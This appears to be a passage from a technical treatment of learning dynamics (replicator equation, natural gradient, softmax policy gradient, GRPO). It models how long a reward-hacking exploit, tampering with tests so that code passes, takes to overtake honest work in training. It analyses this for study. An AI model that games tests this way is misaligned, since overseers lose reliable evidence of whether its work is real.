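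A learner can reach the noiseless limit by taking small steps or, as Barfuss (2020) describes in *Reinforcement Learning Dynamics in the Infinite Memory Limit*, by letting the batch size go to infinity. Both methods assume that the policy changes much more slowly than the learner collects experience. Barfuss tested a batch version of Q-learning, an algorithm that estimates the value of each action, with batches of 50, 500 and 5,000 interactions. The learner's path came closer to the deterministic one as the batches grew, but with the largest batches, 100 policy updates took about 505,000 interactions.

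In Cross learning, averaging each update over a batch of N responses reduces the amount one success adds to a behaviour's probability from about θ to about θ/N. With θ = 0.05 and a starting probability of 1% for the better-rewarded behaviour, a batch of 100 lowers the estimated chance of settling on honest work from 91% to about 0.01%. The midpoint of the takeover still comes after about 460 updates, but these now take 46,000 responses.

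A large batch removes the noise but leaves the steps finite. Falniowski and Mertikopoulos (2025), in *On the discrete-time origins of the replicator dynamics*, compare three step-by-step models that all approach the replicator equation as the steps shrink, but can behave completely differently at a finite step size, even in symmetric games with two actions. With steady rewards and small steps, the finite step size has only a slight effect. If θΔ = 0.01, the log-odds under averaged Cross learning rise by 0.00995 per update when the exploit is rare and by 0.01005 when it is dominant, so they rise in a very nearly straight line.

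### Q-learning and exploration

A Q-learner stores an estimate of each action's value, divides the estimates by a temperature T, and takes a softmax to get its shares. A high temperature makes the choices more random. In 2003 Karl Tuyls and colleagues derived a mean-field equation for this learner, which Bloembergen and colleagues give as

$$\frac{dp_i}{dt} = \frac{\alpha}{T}\,p_i\,(r_i - J) - \alpha\,p_i\Big[\ln p_i - \sum_k p_k \ln p_k\Big],$$

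where α is the learning rate for the estimates. The part containing $r_i - J$ is the replicator equation. The logarithms come from exploration and work like mutation, raising the shares of rare actions and lowering those of common ones regardless of reward.

With two behaviours, the equation in log-odds is

$$\frac{du}{dt} = \alpha\left(\frac{\Delta}{T} - u\right).$$

The log-odds now level off at Δ/T, so the better behaviour never takes over completely. With a reward gap of 0.2, its final share is 88% at T = 0.1 and 98% at T = 0.05.

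Exploration also shortens the time a rare behaviour takes to spread. At T = 0.1, an exploit that starts at 1% reaches 50% after 1.2/α updates, and one that starts at 0.01% takes 1.7/α. Without the exploration term, these times would be 2.3/α and 4.6/α.

In games, exploration changes where learners settle. Garrido-Merchán (2026) explains in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* that they reach quantal response equilibria, in which players favour better actions but do not always choose them. As the temperature falls to zero, these approach Nash equilibria, in which no player can gain by changing only their own strategy. *Exploration stabilizes learning dynamics and promotes cooperation in stochastic games* (2026) extends the analysis to games in which the players' actions also change the state of their environment.

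The equation is exact only for frequency-adjusted Q-learning, a variant that divides each update by the probability of the action taken. Ordinary Q-learning updates only the estimate for the action just taken, so its estimate for a rare exploit changes much more slowly than in the equation.

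## Natural policy gradient and multiplicative weights as exact replicator updates

Cross learning follows the logistic curve only approximately, and only if its steps are small. Multiplicative weights, a rule from online learning (the study of repeated decisions under rewards that may change from round to round), puts the share exactly on the curve after every update, however large the step. It multiplies each behaviour's probability by an exponential of its reward, then rescales the results to add up to one:

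$$p_i \leftarrow \frac{p_i\,e^{\eta r_i}}{\sum_j p_j\,e^{\eta r_j}}.$$

According to Mertikopoulos and Sandholm, the multiplicative weights rule first appeared in work by Vovk and by Littlestone and Warmuth. It is also called exponential weights or Hedge. In a softmax policy, it adds $\eta r_i$ to the logit of behaviour i at every update.

With two behaviours, dividing one new share by the other cancels the denominator. Each update therefore multiplies the odds by $e^{\eta\Delta}$, which adds exactly ηΔ to the log-odds. After n updates,

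$$u_n = u_0 + n\,\eta\Delta,$$

which is the replicator equation's solution at time n. In the coding example with a learning rate of 10, a hundred times the earlier value, the exploit's share goes from 0.1% to 0.7%, 5%, 29%, 75% and 96% in five updates. These are points on the same curve as before, a hundred of the old steps apart.

*Multiplicative weights in monotropic games* (2014) explains that replacing each exponential with its linear approximation, $1+\eta r_i$, gives a discrete version of the replicator equation. The log-odds still rise by the same amount at every update, but that amount now depends on the reward levels as well as the gap between them. With η = 0.1, rewards of 1 and 0.8 add 0.0183 to the log-odds per update, and rewards of 0.3 and 0.1 add 0.0196. The exponential rule adds 0.02 in both cases.

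### The natural gradient of a softmax

The ordinary softmax gradient multiplies the change in each logit by that behaviour's share, so the logit of a rare behaviour barely moves. Sham Kakade's natural policy gradient, proposed in 2002, removes this factor by multiplying the gradient by the inverse of the Fisher information matrix, which measures how much the distribution changes when the parameters move.

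The Fisher matrix is the average outer product of the score function with itself. For a softmax with one logit per behaviour, this works out as

$$F = \mathbb{E}\left[\nabla \ln p_c\,(\nabla \ln p_c)^\top\right] = \operatorname{diag}(p) - p\,p^\top.$$

Multiplying F by the vector r of mean rewards gives, in position i,

$$(F r)_i = p_i r_i - p_i \sum_j p_j r_j = p_i\,(r_i - J),$$

which is the ordinary gradient of J. The gradient is therefore F times r, and the inverse of F cancels the F and leaves r. Each natural gradient step adds $\eta r_i$ to logit i, so it is exactly a multiplicative-weights update. In continuous time it is the replicator equation, as Barzdukas and colleagues show.

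Strictly, F has no inverse, because adding the same constant to every logit leaves the policy unchanged. The natural gradient uses a pseudoinverse, which ignores that direction, so the result equals r up to an additive constant.

When the exploit's share is 1%, the ordinary gradient adds 0.004η to its log-odds per update. The natural gradient adds 0.2η regardless of the share.

The same cancellation occurs when a policy has separate logits for each situation. *Why Policy Gradient Algorithms Work for Undiscounted Total-Reward MDPs* (2025) notes that the pseudoinverse also removes the update's dependence on how often each starting situation occurs. So if every prompt had its own logits, the exploit would spread as fast on a rare prompt as on a common one. *Independent Natural Policy Gradient Always Converges in Markov Potential Games* (2021) derives the multiplicative weights update for several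 agents learning at once, each with its own logits and Fisher matrix.

### Steepest ascent under another measure of distance

A gradient points in the direction of steepest ascent, meaning the direction that gains the most reward for a step of a given length. The answer depends on how one measures length. The Fisher–Rao metric, the measure in Baez's theorem, gives a small change $dp$ in the shares the squared length

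$$\sum_i \frac{dp_i^2}{p_i}.$$

By this measure, raising a share from 1% to 2% has about 25 times the squared length of raising it from 50% to 51%. *The Replicator Equation as an Inference Dynamic* (2009) explains that the metric comes from the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much one distribution differs from another. For small changes, the KL divergence is half the squared length. Biologists call this metric the Shahshahani metric.

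To find the steepest direction, maximise the gain $\sum_i r_i\,dp_i$ for a fixed length, with the changes adding up to zero. At the maximum, $dp_i/p_i$ must be proportional to $r_i - m$ for some number m that is the same for every behaviour. The changes add up to zero only if m is the expected reward J. So

$$dp_i \propto p_i\,(r_i - J),$$

which is the replicator equation. A change in a rare behaviour's share counts as long, so the steepest path makes only small absolute changes to it.

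The result also covers some cases in which the rewards depend on the shares. Harper (2009), in *Information Geometry and Evolutionary Game Theory*, states that the fitnesses must be the ordinary gradient of some function of the shares, which the replicator equation then climbs. In a general game, the players may have no common function to climb. *A geometric decomposition of finite games* (2024) shows that each player instead follows the steepest ascent of its own payoff. Both players in a prisoner's dilemma can therefore keep climbing and still end up worse off, because each one's progress lowers the other's payoff.

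If one measures length in the usual way, as $\sum_i dp_i^2$, the weighting by share disappears. Kaisers, Bloembergen and Tuyls (2012), in *A Common Gradient in Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*, compare the two rules. Gradient ascent directly on the probabilities changes each one by its reward minus the plain average of all the rewards, and this average counts a behaviour with a share of 0.1% as much as a common one. With two behaviours,

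$$\frac{dp}{dt} = \frac{\eta\Delta}{2},$$

so the share rises in a straight line until it hits 100%. In the worked example, an exploit that starts at 0.1% reaches one half at step 50, against step 345 under the replicator equation. It would rise just as fast from a share of exactly zero. A long wait is therefore not a general feature of gradient ascent on reward.

Mertikopoulos and Sandholm describe a family of rules that connects the two cases by giving each behaviour the weight $p_i^{2-q}$. Setting q = 2 gives gradient ascent on the probabilities, and q = 1 gives the replicator equation. As q approaches zero, the weights approach the squares of the shares, so rare behaviours spread even more slowly than under the replicator equation. A behaviour's share can reach zero in a finite time only if q is above 1, so the replicator equation is also a boundary case.

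### Neural Replicator Dynamics

Inverting the Fisher matrix is easy for a table of logits but very expensive for a large neural network, which has a row and a column of the matrix for every parameter. Hennes, Morrill and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Replicator Dynamics*, found a cheap partial substitute. Suppose a network with parameters θ produces the logits, and let $A_i$ be the advantage of action i. If the learner knows every advantage, the ordinary update and theirs are

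$$\eta\sum_i A_i\,\nabla_\theta\, p_i \qquad\text{and}\qquad \eta\sum_i A_i\,\nabla_\theta\, z_i.$$

The second differentiates the logits instead of the probabilities, which changes one line of the algorithm. The derivative of the softmax is F, so leaving it out has the same effect as including it and then multiplying by the inverse of F. The method, NeuRD for short, therefore applies the natural gradient at the softmax and the ordinary gradient to the rest of the network. With a single situation and a table of logits, it is exactly Hedge. In a network, the actions share parameters, so an update meant to raise one logit can also move others, and the log-odds may not rise by exactly ηΔ.

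Hennes and colleagues were motivated by the problem of learning under changing rewards. They used matching pennies, with a payoff of 1 for a match and −1 otherwise, against an opponent who plays heads for the first 40% of the rounds and tails for the rest. They measured regret, the difference between the learner's total payoff and the total from playing the best single action in every round.

Over 100 rounds, always playing tails earns 20. Hedge starts from even odds, moves towards heads for 40 rounds, takes the next 40 to return to even, and then moves towards tails. Apart from a few rounds near even odds, it wins 40 rounds, loses 40 and wins 20, for a total of about 20. Unlearning takes Hedge as long as learning did, but that is fast enough to keep its regret nearly constant however many rounds there are.

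The ordinary softmax gradient's regret grew roughly with the square root of the number of rounds, even though Hennes and colleagues tuned its step size separately for each length. When they added a third action that always lost, the softmax gradient's regret grew in proportion to the number of rounds, while Hedge's stayed constant. By the time the opponent switches, the learner hardly ever plays tails, so the logit for tails rises very slowly.

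The experiments in larger games measured how much the players could gain in total if each switched to a best reply, which is zero at a Nash equilibrium. One test was rock-paper-scissors with a payoff of 20 when rock beats scissors. This payoff changed to 0 after 1,000 iterations and back to 20 after another 1,000, and the players were not reset. The players' average policies moved closer to equilibrium in every phase under NeuRD, but stopped improving under the ordinary gradient.

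NeuRD also came closer to equilibrium, and sooner, in Leduc poker, a simplified game with 936 decision situations. Hennes and colleagues also tested it with neural networks on two small poker games and Goofspiel, a bidding game with 2,124 decision situations. They reversed the sign of all the rewards every 330,000 iterations and repeated each run from 40 random starting networks. NeuRD converged faster in all three games and ended closer to equilibrium.

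These experiments support the mechanism fairly directly, since the factor $p_i$ was the only difference between the two algorithms in the table-based poker runs. But the networks had only two layers, and the only baseline was the plain softmax gradient, without refinements such as better exploration. Later work applied the replicator equation to PPO (proximal policy optimization), a widely used training algorithm, and developers of language models adopted updates that approximate the multiplicative-weights step.

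### The cost of an exact update

Multiplicative weights needs the reward of every behaviour at every update, including behaviours the learner did not try in that update. In NeuRD, a second network, the critic, supplies these rewards by estimating the value of each action. This is practical in poker, where a player has a handful of moves, but not for a language model, which has far too many possible responses.

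A learner can instead use only the reward it received, divided by the probability of the action it took. Mertikopoulos and Sandholm describe this as a standard choice. An action with probability 0.1% then contributes a thousand times its reward, but on only one update in a thousand, so the average is correct. The natural gradient for a single sample has the same weighting, because multiplying the score function of behaviour c by the pseudoinverse of F leaves $1/p_c$ in position c and zero elsewhere, up to a shared constant.

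In the coding example, with η = 0.1 and the expected reward as the baseline, a sampled exploit has an advantage of 0.2. If its share is 0.1%, dividing by the share turns 0.2 into 200, so a single sample raises the log-odds by 20 and takes the exploit to near certainty. If the exploit passed only 90% of the time and the first sampled attempt failed, the log-odds would fall by 80, and the learner would in practice never try it again. In the original example, the average change per update is still 0.02, but the standard deviation is about 0.63.

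With two behaviours, the division multiplies the average change and its standard deviation by the same factor, about 500 at this share, so the samples remain just as informative. However, the steps become too large for the average to describe a single run. Reducing η to 0.005 limits the jump to 1, but moves the midpoint from step 345 to about step 6,900. Larger batches also help, as they do in Cross learning.

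### PPO and mirror descent

PPO and related methods limit how far each update moves the policy. One way to do this is to maximise the expected reward minus a penalty, τ times the KL divergence from the old policy. This is a mirror-descent step, and its solution, which Xu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Approximation of Log-Partition Function in Policy Mirror Descent Induces Implicit Regularization*, take as their starting point, is

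$$p_i \leftarrow \frac{p_i\,e^{r_i/\tau}}{Z},$$

where Z makes the probabilities add up to one. This is multiplicative weights with η = 1/τ.

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Wasserstein Flow Meets Replicator Dynamics*, analysed PPO in this penalised form. As the step size goes to zero and the critic becomes infinitely wide, the policy follows the replicator equation, with the critic supplying the advantages. The policy has no network of its own but is computed from the critic's estimates using the formula above, so every update reaches its target exactly.

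A language model has to approach the target by changing its parameters, and a result from Hennes and colleagues suggests that this matters. They prove that when the target is the shares one replicator step would produce, a single gradient step that reduces the KL divergence between the target and the policy is an ordinary policy gradient step.

Repeated gradient steps towards the same target would complete the replicator step, but this takes a great many steps when the behaviour is rare. With one logit per behaviour and an exploit share of 0.1%, a gradient step of size 1 covers only about 0.2% of the remaining distance in log-odds, so a few passes over each batch would leave the update close to the ordinary gradient.

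A second difficulty is that the learner has to estimate Z from samples. Xu and colleagues show that if only a share p of responses earn a reward, a reliable estimate takes on the order of 1/p samples. When they trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics problems with 16 responses per prompt, training was highly unstable if they estimated Z. The method used to train Kimi K1.5 and K2 avoids the problem by replacing the logarithm of Z with the mean reward divided by τ, and it was stable in the same tests.

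The Kimi approximation is accurate when τ is large, because the steps are then small and the update approaches the replicator equation. When τ is small, the approximation changes the shape of the curve. Suppose τ = 0.05 and responses earn either 1 or 0. The exact step always adds 20 to the log-odds of earning the reward. For the Kimi version, solving Xu and colleagues' formula gives a rise of about 4 if 1% of responses earn the reward, and about 11 if half do. The log-odds then rise slowly at first and faster later, so the wait before the takeover is longer, relative to the takeover itself, than on a logistic curve.

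Even an exact update may not produce a takeover if it treats every response as a separate option. Suppose that 80% of the honest programs for a problem always pass the tests and the other 20% always fail. Multiplicative weights raises the probabilities of tampering and of the passing honest programs by the same factor, since both earn 1. As the failing programs disappear, tampering's share rises from 0.1% to 0.125% and no further. The takeover at step 345 requires the honest success rate to stay at 80%, so training must shift the probability of honest programs as a group, without learning to favour the ones that pass.

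## The ordinary softmax gradient: a longer wait and a different S-curve

The ordinary softmax gradient moves each logit at the rate

$$\frac{dz_i}{dt} = \eta\,p_i\,(r_i - J).$$

The logit of a rare behaviour has a small gradient because moving it barely changes any share.

The ordinary softmax policy gradient has the same right-hand side as the replicator equation, but it gives the rate of change of a logit rather than a share. The factor $p_i$ therefore makes the logit of an exploit with a share of 0.1% move a thousand times more slowly than under the replicator equation. Barzdukas and colleagues call the result a "warped" version of the replicator equation.

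### The same vector, added to different things

The confusion is easy to trace in the sampled updates. Suppose the learner samples behaviour c and earns a reward r, and let $e_c$ be the vector with a 1 for behaviour c and a 0 for every other. Cross learning and REINFORCE with a zero baseline make these updates:

$$p \leftarrow p + \theta r\,(e_c - p), \qquad z \leftarrow z + \eta r\,(e_c - p).$$

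*A Diffusion Analysis of Policy Gradient for Stochastic Bandits* (Lattimore, 2026) writes the policy gradient in the second form. Apart from the step size, Cross learning and REINFORCE add the same vector, but Cross learning adds it to the shares and REINFORCE adds it to the logits. The average of entry i of this vector over samples is $p_i(r_i - J)$.

If the step size is 0.05 and the exploit's share is 0.1%, Cross learning raises that share to 5.1% after one sampled exploit with a reward of 1. REINFORCE raises the exploit's logit by 0.05 and lowers the honest behaviour's logit by 0.05, which increases the share to only 0.11%.

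Bouteiller, Soma and Beltrame (2024) note in *Evolution of Societies via Reinforcement Learning* that the gradient on the logits is the same vector as the replicator update on the shares. They infer that each learner resembles an evolving population of agents that do not learn. This works as an analogy, but the timing of changes in a population under the replicator equation would differ from the learner's. Their simulations of 200,000 learners apply the gradient to the logits, so they do not depend on the analogy.

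To find how the shares move, one has to pass the logit changes through the softmax. A share grows at a rate equal to itself times the difference between its own logit's speed and the share-weighted average speed of all the logits. As Hennes and colleagues show, this gives

$$\frac{dp_i}{dt} = \eta\,p_i\Big[p_i(r_i - J) - \sum_j p_j^2\,(r_j - J)\Big].$$

A small share now slows growth in two ways. The learner rarely samples the behaviour, and when it does, the rise in the logit adds little to the share. Under Cross learning, only the rare sampling slows growth.

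Li points out that a rare behaviour gets a large boost when the learner samples it, because the change in its logit is proportional to $1-p_c$. But that factor is at most 1, only twice its value at a share of one half, so it cannot make up for sampling that is hundreds of times less frequent.

### Solving the two-behaviour case

With two behaviours, the exploit's advantage is Δ(1 − p) and the honest behaviour's is −Δp. Multiplying each by its own share gives logits that move at ηΔp(1 − p) and −ηΔp(1 − p). The log-odds are the difference between the logits, so

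$$\frac{du}{dt} = 2\eta\Delta\,p(1-p).$$

A change in log-odds changes the share by p(1 − p) times as much, which brings in the same factor again:

$$\frac{dp}{dt} = 2\eta\Delta\,p^2(1-p)^2.$$

(With a single logit for the pair, the 2 disappears and every time below doubles.)

To solve for the curve, write p(1 − p) in terms of u. Since $p = 1/(1+e^{-u})$,

$$p(1-p) = \frac{1}{e^u + 2 + e^{-u}} = \frac{1}{2(1+\cosh u)},$$

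where $\cosh u$ is the average of $e^u$ and $e^{-u}$. The equation for the log-odds becomes

$$(1+\cosh u)\,\frac{du}{dt} = \eta\Delta.$$

Now integrate both sides over time. The 1 integrates to u, and $\cosh u$ integrates to $\sinh u$, which is half of $e^u - e^{-u}$. Both are zero at the midpoint, so if the midpoint falls at step $t_m$,

$$u + \sinh u = \eta\Delta\,(t - t_m).$$

This equation gives the step at which the share reaches any chosen value, but no elementary formula gives the share at a chosen step. Without the $\sinh u$ term, the equation would describe the logistic curve. The ordinary gradient therefore takes as long as the replicator equation to go from one share to another, plus extra time from the $\sinh u$ term. Near even odds, the extra time is about equal to the replicator time, so the takeover is half as fast at the midpoint, with a slope of ηΔ/8 instead of ηΔ/4. Far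 from even odds, $\sinh u$ grows exponentially and the extra time is nearly all of the total.

### The example again

An exploit again starts at 0.1% with a reward gap of 0.2, but the learning rate is now 1. The initial log-odds are −6.91, and $\sinh(6.91)$ is about 499.5, so the wait is (6.91 + 499.5)/0.2, or about 2,530 steps. Under the replicator equation, it would be about 35 steps.

| Exploit's share | Step, ordinary gradient | Step, replicator equation |
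|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0 | 0 |
| 0.2% | 1,254 | 3 |
| 1% | 2,262 | 12 |
| 10% | 2,499 | 24 |
| 50% | 2,532 | 35 |
| 90% | 2,565 | 46 |
| 99% | 2,802 | 58 |

The share takes about 66 steps to rise from 10% to 90%, compared with 22 under the replicator equation. The curve is still an S and still symmetric about its midpoint, but it has a very long flat stretch before a fairly quick rise. Half of the wait is spent raising the share from 0.1% to 0.2%.

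While the exploit is rare, the factor $(1-p)^2$ is close to 1 and dp/dt is about $2\eta\Delta p^2$, so 1/p falls linearly. In the example, 1/p starts at 1,000 and drops by 0.4 per step, so it would reach zero after 2,500 steps. Each doubling of the exploit's share takes half as long as the one before, whereas under exponential growth every doubling takes the same time.

The wait is roughly

$$\frac{1}{\eta\Delta}\left(\frac{1}{2p_0} + \ln\frac{1}{p_0}\right),$$

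and for a rare behaviour the first term dominates. An exploit's starting share therefore matters far more than under the replicator equation:

| Starting share | Wait, ordinary gradient | Wait, replicator equation |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 33 | 11 |
| 1% | 270 | 23 |
| 0.1% | 2,532 | 35 |
| 0.01% | 25,000 | 46 |
| One in a million | 2.5 million | 69 |

Making the exploit ten times rarer adds about 12 steps to the wait under replicator dynamics, but multiplies the wait under the ordinary gradient by about ten. The width of the S-curve doesn't change in either case.

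Counting samples also explains the 1/p0. Suppose each update uses one response, with the expected reward as the baseline. When exploits have a share of 0.1%, the learner needs a thousand responses on average to sample one. That sample raises the log-odds by 0.4 and the share by about half, so the next exploit takes about 670 responses, the one after that about 450, and so on. The waits add up to about 3,030 responses, a little more than the mean-field figure because the jumps are large. The standard deviation is about 1,350, mostly from the first few samples, so two runs with identical settings could easily differ by over a thousand steps.

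### The slow finish

The takeover ends as slowly as it begins. The ordinary gradient takes another 2,532 steps after the midpoint to raise the better-rewarded behaviour's share to 99.9%. Long after the midpoint, the competitor's share is about $1/[2\eta\Delta(t-t_m)]$, whereas under the replicator equation it would shrink exponentially.

Mei, Xiao and colleagues (2020), in *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods*, proved that this slow finish occurs with any number of options, given fixed rewards between 0 and 1 and exact gradients. After t steps, the shortfall (the best option's reward minus the expected reward) is at most of order $1/(c^2t)$, where c is the best option's lowest share during training. Once t is large, the shortfall is also at least $\Delta^2/(6t)$, so it cannot shrink faster than 1/t.

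The proof compares the length of the gradient with the shortfall. In continuous time, gradient ascent raises the expected reward at a rate proportional to the squared length of the gradient. Near the end of training, that length is roughly proportional to the shortfall, so the shortfall shrinks at a rate proportional to its own square and falls like 1/t. At the start, the proof guarantees only that the gradient is at least as long as the shortfall times the best option's share, and this product can be tiny even when the shortfall is large.

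The upper bound is very loose for two behaviours. At the paper's learning rate of 2/5, the worked example reaches its midpoint after about 6,330 steps, but the bound guarantees reaching that point only after ten million steps or more. The bound shows that a small starting share can lengthen the wait, but it doesn't give a usable estimate of how long the wait will be.

The same paper gives an example with three options that earn 1.0, 0.9 and 0.1. The worst option starts with a probability of 94%. If the best starts at 5% and the second-best at 1%, the policy is close to optimal after 100 steps. If the second-best starts at 5% and the best at 1%, the second-best takes over first, and the policy takes more than 7,000 steps to leave it.

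One remedy is an entropy bonus, which adds to the objective a temperature τ times the entropy of the policy. Mei and colleagues proved that training then converges exponentially fast, though to a policy that still gives some probability to worse options. With two behaviours, the log-odds obey

$$\frac{du}{dt} = 2\eta\,p(1-p)\,(\Delta - \tau u)$$

and level off at Δ/τ, the same value as for the Q-learner. The bonus removes the slow finish but not the factor p(1 − p) that causes the long wait. With τ = 0.05 and η = 1, an exploit that starts at 0.1% reaches one half after about 1,040 steps instead of 2,530. One that starts at 0.01% takes about 8,300. The bonus shortens the wait considerably, but the wait still grows almost in proportion to 1/p0.

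### Plateaus and the escort transform

A second 2020 paper, *Escaping the Gravitational Pull of Softmax*, by Mei, Xiao and colleagues, studied the delay before the best option takes over rather than the final convergence. It opens with 20 runs on six-option problems with random rewards and random starting policies. Some runs reached the best option quickly, but others stayed near a worse one for so long that they took orders of magnitude more steps, even though the learner had exact gradients.

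To isolate the effect of the starting share, Mei and colleagues gave one option a reward of b + Δ and all the others b. They measured the time until the shortfall fell below 0.9Δ and stayed there. With two behaviours, this is when the better one's share passes 10%. On logarithmic axes, the plot of this escape time against the starting share p0 approached a line of slope −1, meaning that the time was proportional to 1/p0. They also proved that, for any learning rate up to 1, escape from some starting policies takes a time of at least order 1/(Δp0). The exact two-behaviour curve has the same scaling, with a constant of 1/2 when η = 1.

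Mei and colleagues blame the factor $p_i$ in the gradient. Larger learning rates and normalised gradients did not help much in their tests. Their remedy is to replace the softmax with what they call the escort transform,

$$p_i = \frac{|\theta_i|^k}{\sum_j |\theta_j|^k},$$

where the θs are the parameters and k is a number of at least 1. The gradient then contains $p_i^{1-1/k}$ in place of $p_i$, which weakens the penalty for being rare. A very large k brings back the softmax's behaviour, and k = 1 removes the factor altogether, though at the cost of a kink where a parameter crosses zero.

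In their theorem, the learning rate scales with the squared size of the parameters. In continuous time, k = 2 then gives exactly the replicator equation, so the wait grows as $\ln(1/p_0)$. For k = 4 it grows as $1/\sqrt{p_0}$. This fits their test with three options, in which k = 2 performed about as well as multiplicative weights and the softmax got stuck on a plateau. The $1/p_0$ wait therefore comes from combining a softmax with an ordinary gradient, and changing either one can shorten it.

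### Later results

Several later papers find other ways the wait can grow long. *On-Policy and Off-Policy Learning for Large Action Spaces* (2026) proves that, on some problems, softmax gradient ascent needs at least a number of steps proportional to the number of actions to leave a poor region. The 1/p0 law would predict this for a policy that starts with equal shares, since each of K actions then starts at 1/K.

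The wait can be much longer in tasks with many successive decisions. Li, Wei and colleagues (2021), in *Softmax Policy Gradient Methods Can Take Exponential Time to Converge*, constructed a chain of situations with at most three actions in each. With a uniform starting policy and exact gradients, the time needed for each main situation is at least about the time needed for the one two places earlier, raised to the power 1.5. Ignoring constants, a wait of 1,000 steps would grow to about 32,000 and then to 5.6 million. The wait does not grow explosively like this under the natural gradient. The chain is a worst case, and the analysis here leaves out this compounding because it treats a whole response as a single action.

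Mei and Osband (2026), in *Delightful Gradients Accelerate Corner Escape*, change the gradient instead of the softmax. They multiply each option's term by a weight between 0 and 1, which is low for a rare option with a negative advantage. On the three-option problem with a bad start, their method escapes much faster than the ordinary gradient. They describe the escape time as logarithmic in the ratio of the starting shares, but their bound also divides by the total starting share of everything except the dominant option. With two behaviours that total is p0, so the 1/p0 remains. If the exploit's term has weight $w_1$ and the honest term has weight $w_2$, the log-odds rise at the rate

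$$2\eta\Delta\,p(1-p)\,\big[(1-p)\,w_1 + p\,w_2\big],$$

which never exceeds the ordinary gradient's. The method helps when a third option is holding the best one back, but not when the best one is merely rare.

The remaining question is what noise does. Lattimore models the sampled updates as a diffusion, a continuous path with a steady drift and random fluctuations. With two actions and rewards whose noise has a standard deviation of 1, the log-odds drift upwards at the mean-field rate 2ηΔp(1 − p), and the variance of their fluctuations grows by $4\eta^2p(1-p)$ per unit of time. Solving these equations for the mean wait from a small starting share gives about

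$$\frac{1}{2\eta\,(\Delta-\eta)\,p_0}.$$

At a learning rate of Δ/2, noise doubles the mean wait, and at Δ or above the mean wait is infinite. A higher learning rate can therefore lengthen the wait, because when the behaviour becomes rarer by chance, it recovers more slowly. Averaging over a batch reduces the variance and raises this limit on the learning rate in proportion to the batch size.

A few runs can take so long that the mean wait is infinite, but the better behaviour still wins eventually. Jia and Ouyang (2026) prove in *Convergence and Regret of the Policy Gradient for Multi-Armed Bandits* that the same diffusion settles on the best option with probability 1 at any constant learning rate. In *A Lyapunov Analysis of Softmax Policy Gradient for Stochastic Bandits*, Lattimore (2026) extends his guarantee for small learning rates from the diffusion to discrete updates.

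### What carries over from the replicator equation

With two behaviours, the ordinary gradient is the replicator equation with a learning rate of 2ηp(1 − p) in place of η. The share passes through the same values in the same order under both equations, but at different times. It rises when the reward gap is positive, stays constant when the gap is zero, and never leaves 0 or 1 if it starts there. With steady rewards and enough training, both equations therefore lead to the same winner.

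The ordinary gradient matches the replicator equation less closely in other settings. With a third option, the best behaviour can temporarily lose share under the ordinary gradient, but never under the replicator equation. In games, the average policy can also fail to approach a Nash equilibrium under the ordinary gradient even when it approaches one under the replicator equation, as in the rock-paper-scissors tests by Hennes and colleagues.

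Shared parameters can even change which action wins. In *Ordering-based Conditions for Global Convergence of Policy Gradient Methods*, Mei, Dai and colleagues had four actions share two parameters, so raising one action's logit also moved others. In one arrangement both methods found the best action, the natural gradient in 85 steps and the ordinary gradient in 8.5 million. In a second arrangement only the natural gradient found it, and in a third only the ordinary gradient did. With two actions, this kind of sharing cannot reverse the result, because the log-odds depend on a single combination of the parameters and sharing only rescales the learning rate.

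The replicator equation misleads most about timing. Dividing the slope of the log-odds by the learning rate no longer gives the reward gap. In the worked example it gives 0.0004 at the start, when the true gap is 0.2, and dividing by 2p(1 − p) as well recovers the right value. A straight line through the log-odds at shares of 0.1% and 0.2% would put the midpoint near step 12,500, five times too late. If the run stopped at step 2,000, the exploit would have a share of only 0.5%, but another 600 steps would take it to 95%.

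## How group-normalised advantages change the curve

GRPO differs from the ordinary softmax gradient mainly in dividing by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. In a group of G responses to one prompt, the advantage of response i is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \operatorname{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}.$$

Dividing by the group's standard deviation makes a rare outcome count for more. In a group of eight responses with four passes, each pass has an advantage of +1. If only one response passes, its advantage is +2.65.

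The full algorithm also clips large changes in the policy, but Rad and colleagues show that clipping has no first-order effect on the expected update when steps are small. The original version also penalises KL divergence from a reference model. Mroueh (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, proves that with this penalty the success rate settles at a fixed point above the reference model's rate. Many implementations drop the penalty, according to *On the optimization dynamics of RLVR* (2025), and the equations below leave it out.

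### The law for large groups

In a large group, the mean is close to the expected reward J, and the standard deviation is close to that of a single reward, σ. For pass/fail rewards, $\sigma = \sqrt{J(1-J)}$. GRPO's expected update is therefore the ordinary one divided by σ:

$$\frac{dp}{dt} = \frac{2\eta\Delta}{\sigma}\,p^2(1-p)^2.$$

This is the law that Rad and colleagues derive in *Rate or Fate?*. With their single logit for the pair, every time below doubles.

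The standard deviation of a pass/fail reward is at most one half, so for a given η the division at least doubles the speed. It can also change the shape of the curve, because σ depends on p. In the simplest case, the better behaviour always passes and its competitor always fails. Then Δ = 1, J = p and $\sigma = \sqrt{p(1-p)}$, which gives

$$\frac{dp}{dt} = 2\eta\,[p(1-p)]^{3/2}.$$

*Advantage Shaping as Surrogate Reward Maximization* (2025) treats the same effect as a change of objective. With large groups, GRPO maximises $2\arcsin\sqrt{p}$ instead of the success rate $p$, and this function is very steep near $p = 0$.

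The equation has an exact solution. In log-odds, $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$ equals $1/[2\cosh(u/2)]$, so

$$\cosh(u/2)\,\frac{du}{dt} = \eta, \qquad\text{and therefore}\qquad 2\sinh(u/2) = \eta\,(t-t_m),$$

where $t_m$ is the midpoint. Unlike the solution for the ordinary gradient, this one converts into a formula for the share:

$$p(t) = \frac{1}{2}\left[1 + \frac{x}{\sqrt{4+x^2}}\right], \qquad x = \eta\,(t-t_m).$$

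With group-normalised advantages, the curve is a symmetric S. A behaviour with starting share $p_0$ takes $(1-2p_0)/[\eta\sqrt{p_0(1-p_0)}]$ steps to reach the midpoint, or roughly $1/(\eta\sqrt{p_0})$ if it starts out rare. For a starting share of 0.1% and η = 1, that is about 32 steps. Making the behaviour ten times rarer multiplies this time by about 3.2, compared with ten under the ordinary gradient. Long after the midpoint, the competitor's share falls as the inverse square of the time since the midpoint.

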